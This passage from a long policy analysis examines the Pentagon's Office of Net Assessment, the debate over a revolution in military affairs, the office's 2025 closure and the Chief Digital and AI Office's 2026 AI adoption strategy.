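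Evidence on the vulnerability of large warships came from exercises and weapons tests. In a 2002 war game, a Red team using forces that Iran might have by 2007 sank sixteen American ships in a surprise attack. The retired general who led the team later complained that the organisers had scripted most of the game. Krepinevich had warned ten years before the game that people could rig simulations to get the answers they wanted. By 2010 China was testing a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers, but no war had yet put American ships within reach of a modern reconnaissance-strike complex. China had shown that satellites were vulnerable in January 2007, when it destroyed one of its own in orbit.

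The hope for near-perfect information failed. Krepinevich thought that "information dominance" might be essential to success in war, though he also listed ways to defeat it, including decoys, weather and tunnels. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that by about 2015 American commanders might see everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles square. In 1994 he asked the ONA to explore the idea in an imagined Korean war. Watts concludes that experience in Iraq and Afghanistan gave ample reason to think uncertainty would persist. Owens made the boldest claim, but the office's emphasis on information probably made it easier to believe.

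Marshall himself measured progress by analogy with the interwar period. In August 1993 he put the American armed forces "perhaps in 1922". In March 2008 he said they were still "not at 1930". On that scale, they had made less than eight years of interwar progress in more than fourteen years.

Some participants at an ONA workshop in 2009 thought this was absurd, given how many guided weapons the United States now used, and one placed the revolution in the equivalent of the early 1960s. Marshall replied that they were measuring the wrong thing. He argued that guided bombs had only made old methods more efficient against the Taliban and the Iraqi army, and that nobody would know what the mature form of warfare looked like until American forces had reorganised to face an opponent with similar weapons. This is a sensible standard of readiness, but almost nothing short of a war between major powers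 could show that it was wrong as a forecast.

### China and "transformation"

CNAS attributes the office's early warning about China to its close attention to the country's leaders, but the 1992 assessment did not single China out. Krepinevich placed Germany and Japan among the states that could already compete in the new kind of warfare. He put China in a second group, with India, Israel and perhaps Brazil, South Africa and Ukraine, that might begin to compete in about ten years. He also said that China could become a full competitor within twenty years, which was a good estimate, but he said the same of France and Russia. In 1994 Marshall complained that the Pentagon was paying little attention to major rivals that might emerge in twenty to thirty years, but he named none in the published extracts. The office apparently saw early that the United States would again face a great-power rival,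 and it settled on China as the decade went on.

The theory may also have helped bring about what it predicted. Chinese military documents on the Gulf War focused on the need for the services to operate together, and The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) links this focus to the idea of a military revolution, which American analysts had promoted. If that link is right, Chinese officers were partly preparing for a war that Marshall's circle had described. Assessors who publish a theory of future war therefore have to consider that rivals will read it.

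In Washington, the idea became part of the argument for "transformation", the program of military reform associated with Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary from 2001 to 2006. The office's role in this is disputed. Krepinevich wrote in 2002 that his two assessments had led to calls for transformation, and Watts also traces the debate to the 1992 document. There were personal links too. Defense Secretary William Perry put Marshall in charge of a group coordinating the Pentagon's work on military revolutions in 1994, and Watts ran the department's program analysis office in 2001 and 2002.

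But the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* describes a strategy driven mainly by technology, whereas Marshall thought technology would be the least important element of a mature revolution. He wanted the armed forces to experiment with new concepts and units for ten to twenty years before committing to them. It seems that the ONA supplied the vocabulary and some of the people, and the department adopted the part of the theory that was easiest to buy. The office shares some responsibility, because its list of declining weapons was much easier to turn into a budget than its advice to experiment for up to two decades.

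### Skill against technology

The coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War were extraordinarily low, and supporters of the theory took this as a sign of what new technology could do. Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) argued instead that skill and technology had interacted. Coalition troops were far more skilful than the Iraqis, and their advanced weapons let them punish Iraqi mistakes severely. Biddle also rejected the main alternative explanation, that the Iraqis had poor morale, poor leaders or too few troops. He restated his thesis in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

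Suppose a new tank sight cuts an attacker's losses by a fifth against defenders who dig in and hide well, and by nine-tenths against defenders who do not. Someone who had seen only the second kind of battle would greatly overestimate the sight and be badly surprised by a competent enemy.

Biddle later generalised the argument in his book *Military Power*. He held that "force employment", the way an army uses its people and weapons, explains victory and defeat better than technology or numbers do. In 1994 Marshall was willing to shrink the armed forces, and even let some units become less ready for war, to free money for long-term work. If Biddle is right, such cuts could reduce the skill that makes advanced weapons effective.

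The air campaigns of the 1990s encouraged the same misreading. *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* recounts how Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could largely achieve its goals from the air, even though substantial local ground forces were fighting in both places.

Biddle says that none of the definitions of a military revolution identifies a period of revolutionary change since 1918. Watts objects that Biddle gets this result by leaving out nuclear weapons. That is a good objection to a claim about all warfare, but it doesn't much help the 1992 assessment, which made an argument about conventional forces.

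A better defence is that Marshall agreed with much of Biddle's argument. He, too, thought that concepts, training and organisation mattered more than equipment, and he refused to treat easy victories over weak opponents as proof. But Biddle saw continuity in methods since 1918, while Marshall expected a change as large as the arrival of armoured divisions. Lawrence, a military historian, also sees continuity and prefers the term "evolution in military affairs".

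The definition makes the dispute hard to settle. Krepinevich counted at least two earlier revolutions in the twentieth century and probably two in the nineteenth. The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray reserve "military revolution" for changes that remake states and societies as well as armies, and they find five in the West since about 1618, according to the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*. They call smaller changes within the armed forces "revolutions in military affairs". Well-informed people can read the same history and count none, four or five, so the label is of little use to a defense secretary. The four elements are more useful because someone can look for each of them.

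### The four elements and AI

Writers who apply the idea to AI disagree, partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that drones have transformed the battlefield in Ukraine by evolution rather than revolution. It predicts that AI and drones will keep changing how wars are fought, but that technology alone probably won't bring about the next revolution. Strachan (2026), in *War and Technology*, also thinks that technology has changed battles without overturning the principles of war. But he says three developments may now amount to a real revolution: the prospect of general AI, the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and software for operations across several domains. Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, suggests separating the technological factors from the human ones, much as Krepinevich did.

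An assessor can find evidence of three of the four elements. Contracts and budgets show which AI systems the armed forces are buying and connecting. A rival's concepts may appear in its military journals, which is how Marshall's office learned what the Soviets were thinking. New units, new career paths and large exercises are hard to hide for long.

Technology is usually the easiest element to observe, but it is the hardest when private firms build it. In 1992 Krepinevich could begin with weapons that the Gulf War had just displayed. A company can use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders can test it, and it has commercial reasons to keep the details secret. A rival's laboratory would be even harder to observe. Self-improvement would make the problem worse, because if a model can help design its successor, an assessment that takes a year, as Krepinevich's did, could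 describe a system several generations out of date by the time the secretary reads it.

A foreign analyst who judged only by the state of the technology would have overestimated what the United States was about to do with robotic weapons. By 2005 a program sponsored by the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky military research, had apparently produced a small robotic weapon that could circle over an area, recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers and attack them without further instructions. The Air Force dropped it because senior officers were uneasy about autonomous robots on the battlefield. The Army continued work on the technology for a while, then cancelled its own program in April 2010.

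More capable AI might weaken that constraint. If a system could devise operational concepts, test them in simulation and propose new units, a state might do in a few years what took the interwar armies twenty. Krepinevich expected the intervals between revolutions to shorten, possibly until they overlapped, and he named robotics among the technologies that could cause this. But a commander would still have to trust the system's proposals, and officers would still object if it proposed abolishing their units. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and this matters because Marshall's advice to experiment for ten or twenty years depends on having that much time.

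Krepinevich's historical cases suggest two ways military competition in AI could develop. If AI is like the tank, several countries will have it and the advantage will go to whoever learns to use it best. If it is more like the atomic bomb, its value will be so obvious that everyone able to compete will start at once, and organisation will matter less at first. But an explosion made the bomb's arrival obvious, while a laboratory could pass a comparable point in AI without any public event.

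The ONA's published work on military revolutions offers little evidence about its own studies of AI. The 1992 assessment discusses automated engagements and robotics but not AGI. In 2009 the office sponsored three workshops to consider how war might change by mid-century. The first discussions covered cyberwar, biotechnology, nanotechnology and directed energy. Watts reports that Marshall found the results too sweeping and short of detail, and narrowed the subject to precision strike by the third workshop. The narrower focus produced a better study of precision strike, which had nearly two decades of combat data behind it. The change also suggests that the office found it hard to say anything useful about technologies that lacked such data, as AGI would.

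These documents contain little about the years from 2011 to 2025, when AI advanced fastest. The office may well have commissioned work on AI then without publishing it. Hegseth's order in March 2025 cancelled all of the office's research contracts, including any on AI that were still running.

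## The influence of the Office of Net Assessment and its closure in 2025

The ONA commanded no forces and bought no weapons, so it could affect military decisions only by persuading people who did. Its influence depended on having no program of its own to protect and on its director being able to take findings directly to the Secretary of Defense.

Independence affects what analysts are willing to write. Suppose an officer on the Air Force staff concludes that a new fighter will be useless against China within fifteen years. Her next promotion may depend on generals who have spent a decade getting the fighter funded, so she will probably soften her conclusion. An analyst in Marshall's office had no superiors with that kind of stake in a program. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom, according to Krepinevich, who defended the office in the article CNAS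 posted on 2 April 2025.

Direct access to the secretary meant that the fighter's backers couldn't block the analyst's paper, but the secretary could still leave it unread. The New York Times report *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, notes that the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and personal relationship with the director.

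The two conditions can also conflict. A director who wants the secretary's attention has a reason to work on what the secretary already cares about, and perhaps to help with the secretary's plans. The more involved the office becomes in those plans, the harder it is for its analysts to judge them impartially.

Outsiders have trouble tracing the office's influence. Eliot Cohen, quoted in the same report, wrote that some of Marshall's products went to only one or two readers. Very few people could know whether such a paper changed anyone's mind.

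### Schlesinger and the Soviet burden

James Schlesinger, who chose Marshall for the job, was about as receptive to him as any director could hope. In The Hill's *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), Eliot Wilson, a former British parliamentary official, even credits Schlesinger with effectively designing the office.

Marshall's staff of a dozen had not produced the CIA's estimate of the Soviet defense burden and had no weapon to promote, so they could dispute the estimate at little risk to themselves. If Krepinevich is right that their work led the CIA to raise it, this small office had a large effect.

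However, Krepinevich doesn't date the revision or separate the ONA's contribution from the work of the CIA's own economists. He also doesn't name any decision Schlesinger made because of the revision. The revival of the B-1, the main purchase he connects with the office's work on the Soviet Union, came more than five years after Schlesinger left the Pentagon. The case is fairly good evidence that a small independent office could help correct a much larger agency, but weaker evidence that the correction changed what the secretary did.

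### Rumsfeld's review

When Donald Rumsfeld became secretary in 2001, he asked Marshall, then nearly eighty, to review defense strategy. According to the Times report, Rumsfeld relied on him heavily in the early 2000s to develop ways to defeat adversaries quickly through speed, precision munitions and better surveillance.

Rumsfeld clearly listened to Marshall and acted on at least some of his advice, since he based "transformation" on similar ideas. It is harder to say which decisions would have been different without Marshall. The Times report doesn't name a weapon, a budget cut or a war plan that came out of his work. The Pentagon had also been discussing a revolution in warfare for most of a decade when Rumsfeld arrived, so he could have picked up the same ideas from many other people. The emphasis on quick victory fits badly with the caution Marshall had urged in the 1990s, which is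 another reason to doubt that it came mainly from him.

The office lost independence in any case, because an assessor who helps a secretary invent a way of fighting can no longer judge it as an outsider. Some critics told the Times that the office had too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant threats. Its job was to look past current wars, but an assessor who had helped shape the secretary's ideas about quick victory would have found it awkward to report that both wars had become long.

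### AirSea Battle

Krepinevich reports that the ONA concluded four years before the Soviet collapse that Moscow was in fundamental decline and that the United States should start thinking about Beijing. (His own 1992 assessment was less definite about China.) Over the next two decades the office sponsored a series of planning exercises, which according to Krepinevich showed that the American armed forces had no concept for defending their allies in the region against a Chinese attack.

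AirSea Battle was meant to fill the gap. According to the Times report, stealthy bombers and submarines would open with a "blinding campaign" against China's long-range surveillance radars, and a larger naval assault would follow. The plan applies the logic of the reconnaissance-strike complex in reverse. China's missiles threaten American ships only if sensors can locate the ships, so the United States would attack the sensors first.

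The Air Force and the Navy acted on the office's findings by setting up an Air-Sea Battle office in 2010, but Krepinevich writes that rivalry between the services then obstructed the work. The ONA had persuaded both services, but they had budgets to defend, and it had no authority to make them cooperate. Only the secretary or the deputy secretary could have done that. Robert Gates, the secretary at the time, seems not to have been especially enthusiastic about the ONA, since he proposed in 2011 to cut its research budget by a little over $1 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains*.

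The office continued with a second concept, "Archipelagic Defense", for deterring attacks on the chain of islands from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines to Indonesia. Krepinevich claims that the concept has significantly influenced Japanese defense planning and that many of its elements now appear in American plans. He may be right, but he names no Japanese or American official who says so, and both countries had other reasons to strengthen the islands' defenses as China's forces grew. He also has some stake in the office's reputation, because he is a former president of CSBA, the institute that published much of the thinking of Marshall's circle.

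The office also went beyond diagnosis by promoting AirSea Battle. After championing a blinding campaign for years, it was less well placed than an analyst who had only identified the missing concept to ask whether Chinese leaders would mistake the campaign for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

The secretary might do little with an independent study even when it reached him. Ashton Carter, secretary from 2015 to 2017, was surprised that the office wanted to study a long war with China or Russia, but let it go ahead. The 2016 study warned that the United States would face shortages of rare-earth metals and skilled workers and couldn't increase munitions production quickly. Krepinevich complains that Pentagon officials didn't heed these warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

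### Earlier threats to the office

Secretaries before Hegseth had also considered closing or moving the ONA. In 1997 William Cohen thought about moving it out of the Pentagon building to the National War College. In 2013 Chuck Hagel looked into closing it, and six former defense secretaries from both parties wrote to "strongly urge" him to keep it. Krepinevich observes that secretaries have come closest to closing or moving the office early in their tenure, before they have had time to see what it can do.

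Hagel kept the office but lowered its place in the Pentagon hierarchy. From December 2013, Marshall was to report to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy instead of directly to the secretary, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* (2013). An official summary carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, presented the change as a way to better ensure the office's long-range comparative analysis. The Heritage Foundation had already warned in a commentary that burying the office in the bureaucracy would threaten Marshall's access to senior officials.

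It is unclear how much the move changed in practice. By 2016 Carter, who had used the office's work since the Clinton administration, was approving its studies himself, which suggests that a secretary's interest mattered more than the office's place in the organization chart. That interest could also shift the office's attention to near-term questions. When Carter chose Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, to succeed Marshall in 2015, the Washington Post reported that the choice reflected his wish for assessments of near-term threats as well as long-range studies. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* is the source for this and also gives the fullest account of what Hegseth ordered a decade later.

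### The order of 13 March 2025

Hegseth closed the office with a memo in which he told the Pentagon's Performance Improvement Officer and its Director of Administration and Management to move all the ONA's civilian staff to other "mission critical positions" in the department. Military staff were to return to their services for new assignments.

He also told the department's top acquisition official to make sure contracting officers ended every contract awarded for the ONA. Breaking Defense expected this to affect a number of think tanks and research organizations in Washington. Some of the lost work may have concerned AI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) lists "machine intelligence" among the topics of the ONA's open calls for research, along with naval warfare, space and war games. It explains the term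 as machine learning, automated reasoning, human-computer interaction and robotics. The ONA evidently wanted research on AI, but the list doesn't show what it received or whether any of it dealt with AGI.

Hegseth gave the deputy secretary 30 days, until 12 April, to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Because Hegseth dispersed the staff first, whoever rebuilt the office would probably have to do so without the people who had learned the method on the job.

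The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges while maintaining accountability and efficiency". He added that the department remained committed to rigorous, forward-looking assessments. According to the Times report, he did not explain how the new office's mission would differ from the old one's.

The department gave a second, less formal reason on 14 March, when its rapid-response account on X accused the ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", according to RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school. The phrase is the Trump camp's name for the investigation into links between Russia and Trump's 2016 campaign. RSIS's commentator concluded from the post that politics was at least part of the motive, which is a reasonable reading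 because the department itself raised the connection.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had been investigating the office since 2019, supplied a third line of argument. In January 2025 he met Hegseth, who was still a nominee, and recommended closing the ONA, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In a follow-up letter requesting records on 7 February, Grassley (2025) complained that the office had never fully answered his earlier requests. Hegseth signed the order five weeks later.

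### Grassley's charges about contracts

Grassley's investigation began with Stefan Halper, a professor who wrote studies for the ONA. Halper was also an FBI informant during the Russia investigation. He secretly recorded conversations with the Trump campaign advisers Carter Page and George Papadopoulos, according to *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts*, an article about the closure in the conservative outlet The Federalist. In January 2019 Grassley asked the Pentagon's inspector general whether the office had used Halper's contracts for partisan politics or wasted the money.

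The answer came that July from Scarrah (2019), in *DoD OIG Review of ONA Contracts with Professor Stefan Halper*. The office had awarded Halper four contracts, worth about $1.05 million in all:

| Date of award | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | China's use of psychological, media and legal warfare | $197,626 |
| July 2014 | China in 2030 | $204,000 |
| September 2015 | Russian-Chinese collaboration against the United States | $244,960 |
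| September 2016 | China's slowing economy, India and the rest of South Asia | $411,575 |

The inspector general's staff found that Halper had delivered the studies and charged no more than the agreed prices. Some commissioned papers for the last contract arrived about three weeks late, but the main report arrived early. ONA analysts had rated all four proposals acceptable or outstanding. The description of the finished work contains nothing about the Trump campaign.

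Wilson argues in The Hill that the connection to Trump was tangential because much of the money predated his candidacy. That is partly true, since Trump entered the race in June 2015 and the two contracts awarded before then account for about 38 percent of the total. The largest contract dates from September 2016, less than two months before the election. The timing makes Grassley's question fair, but it doesn't show that the ONA paid for anything except studies of Asia and Russia.

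The inspector general found much worse problems with Halper's research methods. In his proposals, Halper had promised to interview senior officials and visit leading institutions. Of the 2,255 footnotes that the inspector general's staff counted in the work he delivered under the four contracts, only 12 cited an interview he had conducted. In one report he claimed 69 interviews but did not include the transcripts, and the ONA had obtained nothing to verify that the interviews had taken place. For the study of Russia and China, Halper had proposed $9,260 of travel, including trips to Beijing and Moscow. He billed $14,718 for three trips to London and one to New York, and the ONA couldn't explain the difference.

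ONA staff told the inspector general that this was normal. They judged a study by its content, did not check it against the promised work, and did not ask contractors to prove where they had been or whom they had met. The lack of checks was a weakness in the research as well as in the bookkeeping, because a claim about Chinese intentions is worth more if it comes from people who know Chinese officials, and a reader who can't tell whether the interviews took place can't judge how far to trust the claim.

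Grassley (2019) concluded from the review that the office's internal controls were "weak or non-existent". On travel and interviews he was largely right. The problem also went back well before Baker, since the review attributes the decisions on the first three contracts to Marshall. (The third award came eight months after Marshall retired, so either he had decided early or the review is wrong about that one.)

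The inspector general returned to the subject in the 2022 audit. The ONA had received 92 research and support contracts worth $35.4 million between fiscal year 2016 and late 2020. The auditors examined 23 of them, worth $13.5 million, and concluded that officials had inappropriately approved $9.8 million in invoices.

That figure mostly concerns who was entitled to approve payment, not money lost. Each contract should have a representative who checks the work and holds a letter of appointment from the contracting officer. On 20 of the contracts, ONA staff did this job without the letter, so an invoice could count as improperly approved even if the contractor had done everything asked of it. The auditors warned that the office might not have received all the services it paid for, because some contracts lacked a plan for checking the work, but their summary reports no theft or fraud.

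The auditors also blamed Washington Headquarters Services, which awards contracts for the whole Office of the Secretary of Defense. It had appointed representatives late, reviewed files poorly, and assigned an official without the right security clearance to a contract involving classified material. Its delays put $4.6 million of the ONA's 2021 budget at risk of going unspent. The auditors recommended better records, regular meetings and refresher training, and Baker accepted all the recommendations addressed to him.

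In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record (2022), Grassley acknowledged the contracting office's part in the problem and said that the missing paperwork left the door "wide open to fraud, theft, and improper payments". That risk is a good reason to tighten controls on contract paperwork, but a poor reason to close the ONA and leave the contracting office running.

### Had the office stopped doing net assessments?

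Grassley's more serious charge, reported by The Washington Times (2020) in July 2020, was that the office had not done a net assessment since 2007. He said Baker had testified to this at an administrative hearing. Grassley also said that the Pentagon had revised the office's directive that April and removed the word "shall" from a phrase about producing net assessments. He proposed halving the office's $20 million budget. Fox News (2025) repeated the charge after the closure and mentioned emails in which Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had complained to the director.

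If the charge is true, the office did not use its distinctive method for most of its last two decades, a problem that better contract files would not have solved. The argument that closing the office would destroy a unique capability would then be much weaker.

The charge is doubtful in its simplest form. The 2022 audit says that the office's products included highly classified net assessments, and that these could take several years. Krepinevich mentions new assessments of military developments in the Indo-Pacific after 2010. In *Office of Net Assessment*, a speech to the Senate, Grassley (2020) said that the office existed to produce an annual net assessment, which is a demanding standard for a product that takes years to make.

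But these doubts don't refute the charge, because Grassley attributed it to the office's own director. The auditors were checking contracts and may have repeated the office's description of itself. The office may also have kept producing studies, games and concepts but finished few or no full comparisons of the kind Marshall had defined in 1973, which would reconcile the evidence. Grassley put the question to the inspector general in *Letter to Sean O'Donnell, Acting Inspector General of the Department of Defense*, and asked whether other Pentagon offices were doing net assessments instead. In October 2020 the inspector general announced an evaluation of the ONA's policies and procedures, according to Grassley (2020). In February 2025 Grassley was still asking how many formal net assessments the office had completed since 2007, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley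 Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse*, so he had apparently never received a satisfactory count.

Because its assessments were secret, the ONA could not answer this charge by listing published reports. It would have had to show the assessments to people cleared to read them, and Grassley's complaints suggest that it did not do so to his satisfaction.

### Replies to the closure

Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who leads CSBA, thought the timing was wrong. He told the Times that the present "looks a lot like the Cold War" and that the department was discarding an office that had helped its leaders through that period. Jack Reed, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, called the closure shortsighted and said it would undermine preparation for future conflicts.

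Krepinevich answered the suggestion that the office was working on the wrong things by citing a source familiar with its activities, who told him that it was already studying seven of Hegseth's 17 top priorities. This is a useful reply to Parnell, though it rests on one unnamed person. It is also in some tension with the rest of Krepinevich's case, because an office busy studying the current secretary's priorities is somewhat less likely to tell him that they are wrong.

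Wilson saw the closure as a vendetta, made easier by Hegseth's lack of interest in war in 2050. He pointed out that Britain had done the opposite. In 2020 its defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced an Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, partly modelled on Marshall's, to put uncomfortable questions to his own ministry. RSIS's commentator predicted that the closure would help China and make Washington more likely to misjudge it in a crisis.

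These predictions are hard to test because Wilson expected the worst effects to take years to appear, and even then nobody will know what the office would have advised. The defenders have a stronger argument about cost. Grassley put the savings at more than $20 million a year, about 0.002 percent of the defense budget, and the true figure is lower because Hegseth reassigned the staff and kept paying them. A single good warning about a war with China could be worth many times that sum. But the defenders assume that the office was still as capable of giving one in 2025 as it had been under Marshall in the 1970s, and the dispute over 2007 makes that uncertain.

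### Whether the office still exists

Public accounts conflict on what happened next. Wikipedia's article *Office of Net Assessment*, in a copy from March 2026, says that Hegseth temporarily abolished the office, then restored it with a smaller budget. It cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 by Dan Lamothe, Noah Robertson and Ellen Nakashima, "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment".

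The department's own historians, however, place Net Assessment among "former and disestablished positions" in a list of key officials updated on 24 June 2026 (Department of Defense, 2026). According to the entry, Hegseth abolished both the office and the director's post on 13 March 2025, and Baker's term ended that day. The entry does not mention a revival, and the section on current officials lists no director of net assessment. The April edition used the same heading.

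Both accounts could be right. The list covers senior posts and is marked as not comprehensive, so it could easily omit a small office whose head had lost rank. It is also inconsistent about downgraded posts. It puts the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties post among the former positions, although Hegseth's memo of 16 October 2025 only removed its status as a principal staff assistant. But it still lists the Strategic Capabilities Office under principal staff assistants, five months after Hegseth withdrew that status from the office's director.

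The historians revised the list eight months after the Post's report, but they did not mention a smaller office and left the entry saying that Hegseth had disestablished the office itself. This is some evidence against the Post's report. It still seems more likely that a smaller, lower-ranking office exists than that the Post was mistaken, but a named director, a new charter or a budget line would be better evidence than either source.

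If the office does exist, its lower rank makes direct access to the secretary doubtful but not impossible. The director of the Strategic Capabilities Office still works directly with the secretary, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*. The same article reports that in January 2026 Hegseth made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responsible for advising him on whether the United States is gaining an advantage in the global technology competition. Michael has access to Hegseth, but he also runs many of the programs meant to produce that advantage.

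Hegseth has since ordered a separate study of the future of war. In a 2026 speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, he announced Project Meridian, a 120-day effort led by Elon Musk, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which relays a Politico report. The group will identify the areas and capabilities that the United States must master, but Hegseth said it would not write new strategies or policies. Musk and Luckey both have companies that could sell the Pentagon some of those capabilities.

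## Adoption: what the Chief Digital and AI Office is for

The CDAO's job is adoption, which means putting existing or near-term AI systems into the armed forces' daily work and operations. Both it and the Office of Net Assessment lost rank in 2025, but the CDAO kept its programs and legal basis, and Hegseth gave it much more to do in January 2026.

### Duties and rank

The CDAO's legal basis is section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under that section to "develop, mature, and transition artificial intelligence technologies into operational use". The center coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. Its early assignments were practical, such as predicting when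 equipment would need maintenance, helping with disaster relief and improving office procedures.

Hicks made the CDAO the center's successor in a memorandum of 8 December 2021. The center had come under the department's Chief Information Officer, but the new office would report directly to the deputy secretary. A memorandum of 1 February 2022 then listed its functions. The CDAO would lead strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, remove barriers to their adoption, and build digital infrastructure for the rest of the department. It would also spread proven tools and provide digital help quickly in a crisis. The staff could carry out all of these functions without comparing American and Chinese prospects over the long term, although someone writing an AI strategy may well have to think about China or the next decade.

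The units that merged in 2022 brought more than 20 working groups and similar bodies. FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* reports that the CDAO's leaders combined these into one council of four-star rank, the level of the most senior generals and admirals. Greg Allen, a former director of strategy at the JAIC, welcomed the higher rank but asked which questions the council would decide and which it would only advise on.

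In June 2024, more than two years after the deputy secretary had ordered a policy on AI, the main documents were still drafts, and the DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the rest of the department lacked a clear definition of the CDAO's responsibilities. The CDAO has since received a charter that gives it the main responsibility for overseeing policy on developing and deploying AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

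In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Feinberg put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which reopened the question of how much the office mattered. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC. He thought the armed forces would take the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. An unnamed former official was less sure, and thought that moving AI into the department's ordinary structure might mean it had become a normal part of the work. But to the official, a research directorate seemed an odd home for an office that had to deploy software quickly and widely.

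The CDAO (2025) said in a statement that the move would speed up the department's transformation. Andrew Mapes, its acting deputy head, made the same claim nine months later in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes was unlikely to contradict his superiors publicly, but the department launched GenAI.mil only four months after the move, which gives his claim some support. On adoption, Shanahan's fear therefore looks exaggerated. The loss of rank matters more if the office has to report bad news, because its head now answers to Emil Michael, whose job is to make the department's technology programs succeed.

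Congress could change this. The Congressional Research Service cites a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Congress required the unit's director to report to the secretary of defense because being under the same under secretary had reportedly limited the unit's influence.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the office's current program in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", which is very close to announcing a military revolution. Krepinevich spent about a year with panels of experts before he reached a similar conclusion about precision weapons, and Marshall still called that conclusion a hypothesis two years later. Hegseth made his own claim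 a premise of the strategy and assigned nobody to test it.

The strategy's main instrument is a set of seven "pace-setting projects", which the CDAO supports with data, computing power and policy:

| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders plan campaigns and carry out attacks |
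| Ender's Foundry | AI improves military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies less on fixed deployments and more on changing pressure |
| GenAI.mil | About three million staff get access to commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over parts of office work |

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration with real users within six months. He also told every armed service, combatant command and defense agency to pick at least three of its own projects to follow the same approach, and told the CDAO to rank these projects by speed and impact.

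Hegseth wrote that the department must treat how quickly it updates systems and how quickly people adopt them as "decisive variables". He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refuse the CDAO access to data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

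Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the aims its developers intended, though in a Pentagon memorandum it could also mean agreement among offices.

Parts of the strategy come close to the work Marshall wanted done. Marshall had urged the armed forces to experiment with new concepts and units, and Swarm Forge is meant to do that. Hegseth also told the Joint Staff to name a senior official who would follow the services' work on AI concepts and report to him every quarter. These reports could give the secretary evidence about two of Krepinevich's four elements, those concerning concepts and organisation, but they cover only American forces. Hegseth also allowed six months for a first result, far less than the ten to twenty years Marshall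 allowed for experiments.

Project Grant might involve more analysis of rivals, since deterring a country requires some idea of what its leaders fear. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* calls its description the most mysterious of the seven projects. The strategy also has a classified annex with further initiatives, so the public list may leave out relevant work.

Ten months later, on 13 November 2026, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office as a result of Trump's order on terminology. Cameron Stanley, who had led it since January, had come from Amazon's cloud business and had earlier run Project Maven. He said the office's mission was now to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". His statement gives the office a goal but does not require anyone to find out whether AI can achieve it.

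The Pentagon disclosed less about the office's leadership after the change. Vincent reports that the office's new website names only Stanley and Mapes, while the old one listed the heads of programs and mission areas. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said Maven's director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and several other senior jobs were empty.

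### How the main programs work

Maven began in 2017 as a project to analyse images and video. Its software detects objects and marks those that look unusual or important, so analysts do not have to watch all the footage themselves. The Maven Smart System combines these detections with other information for commanders.

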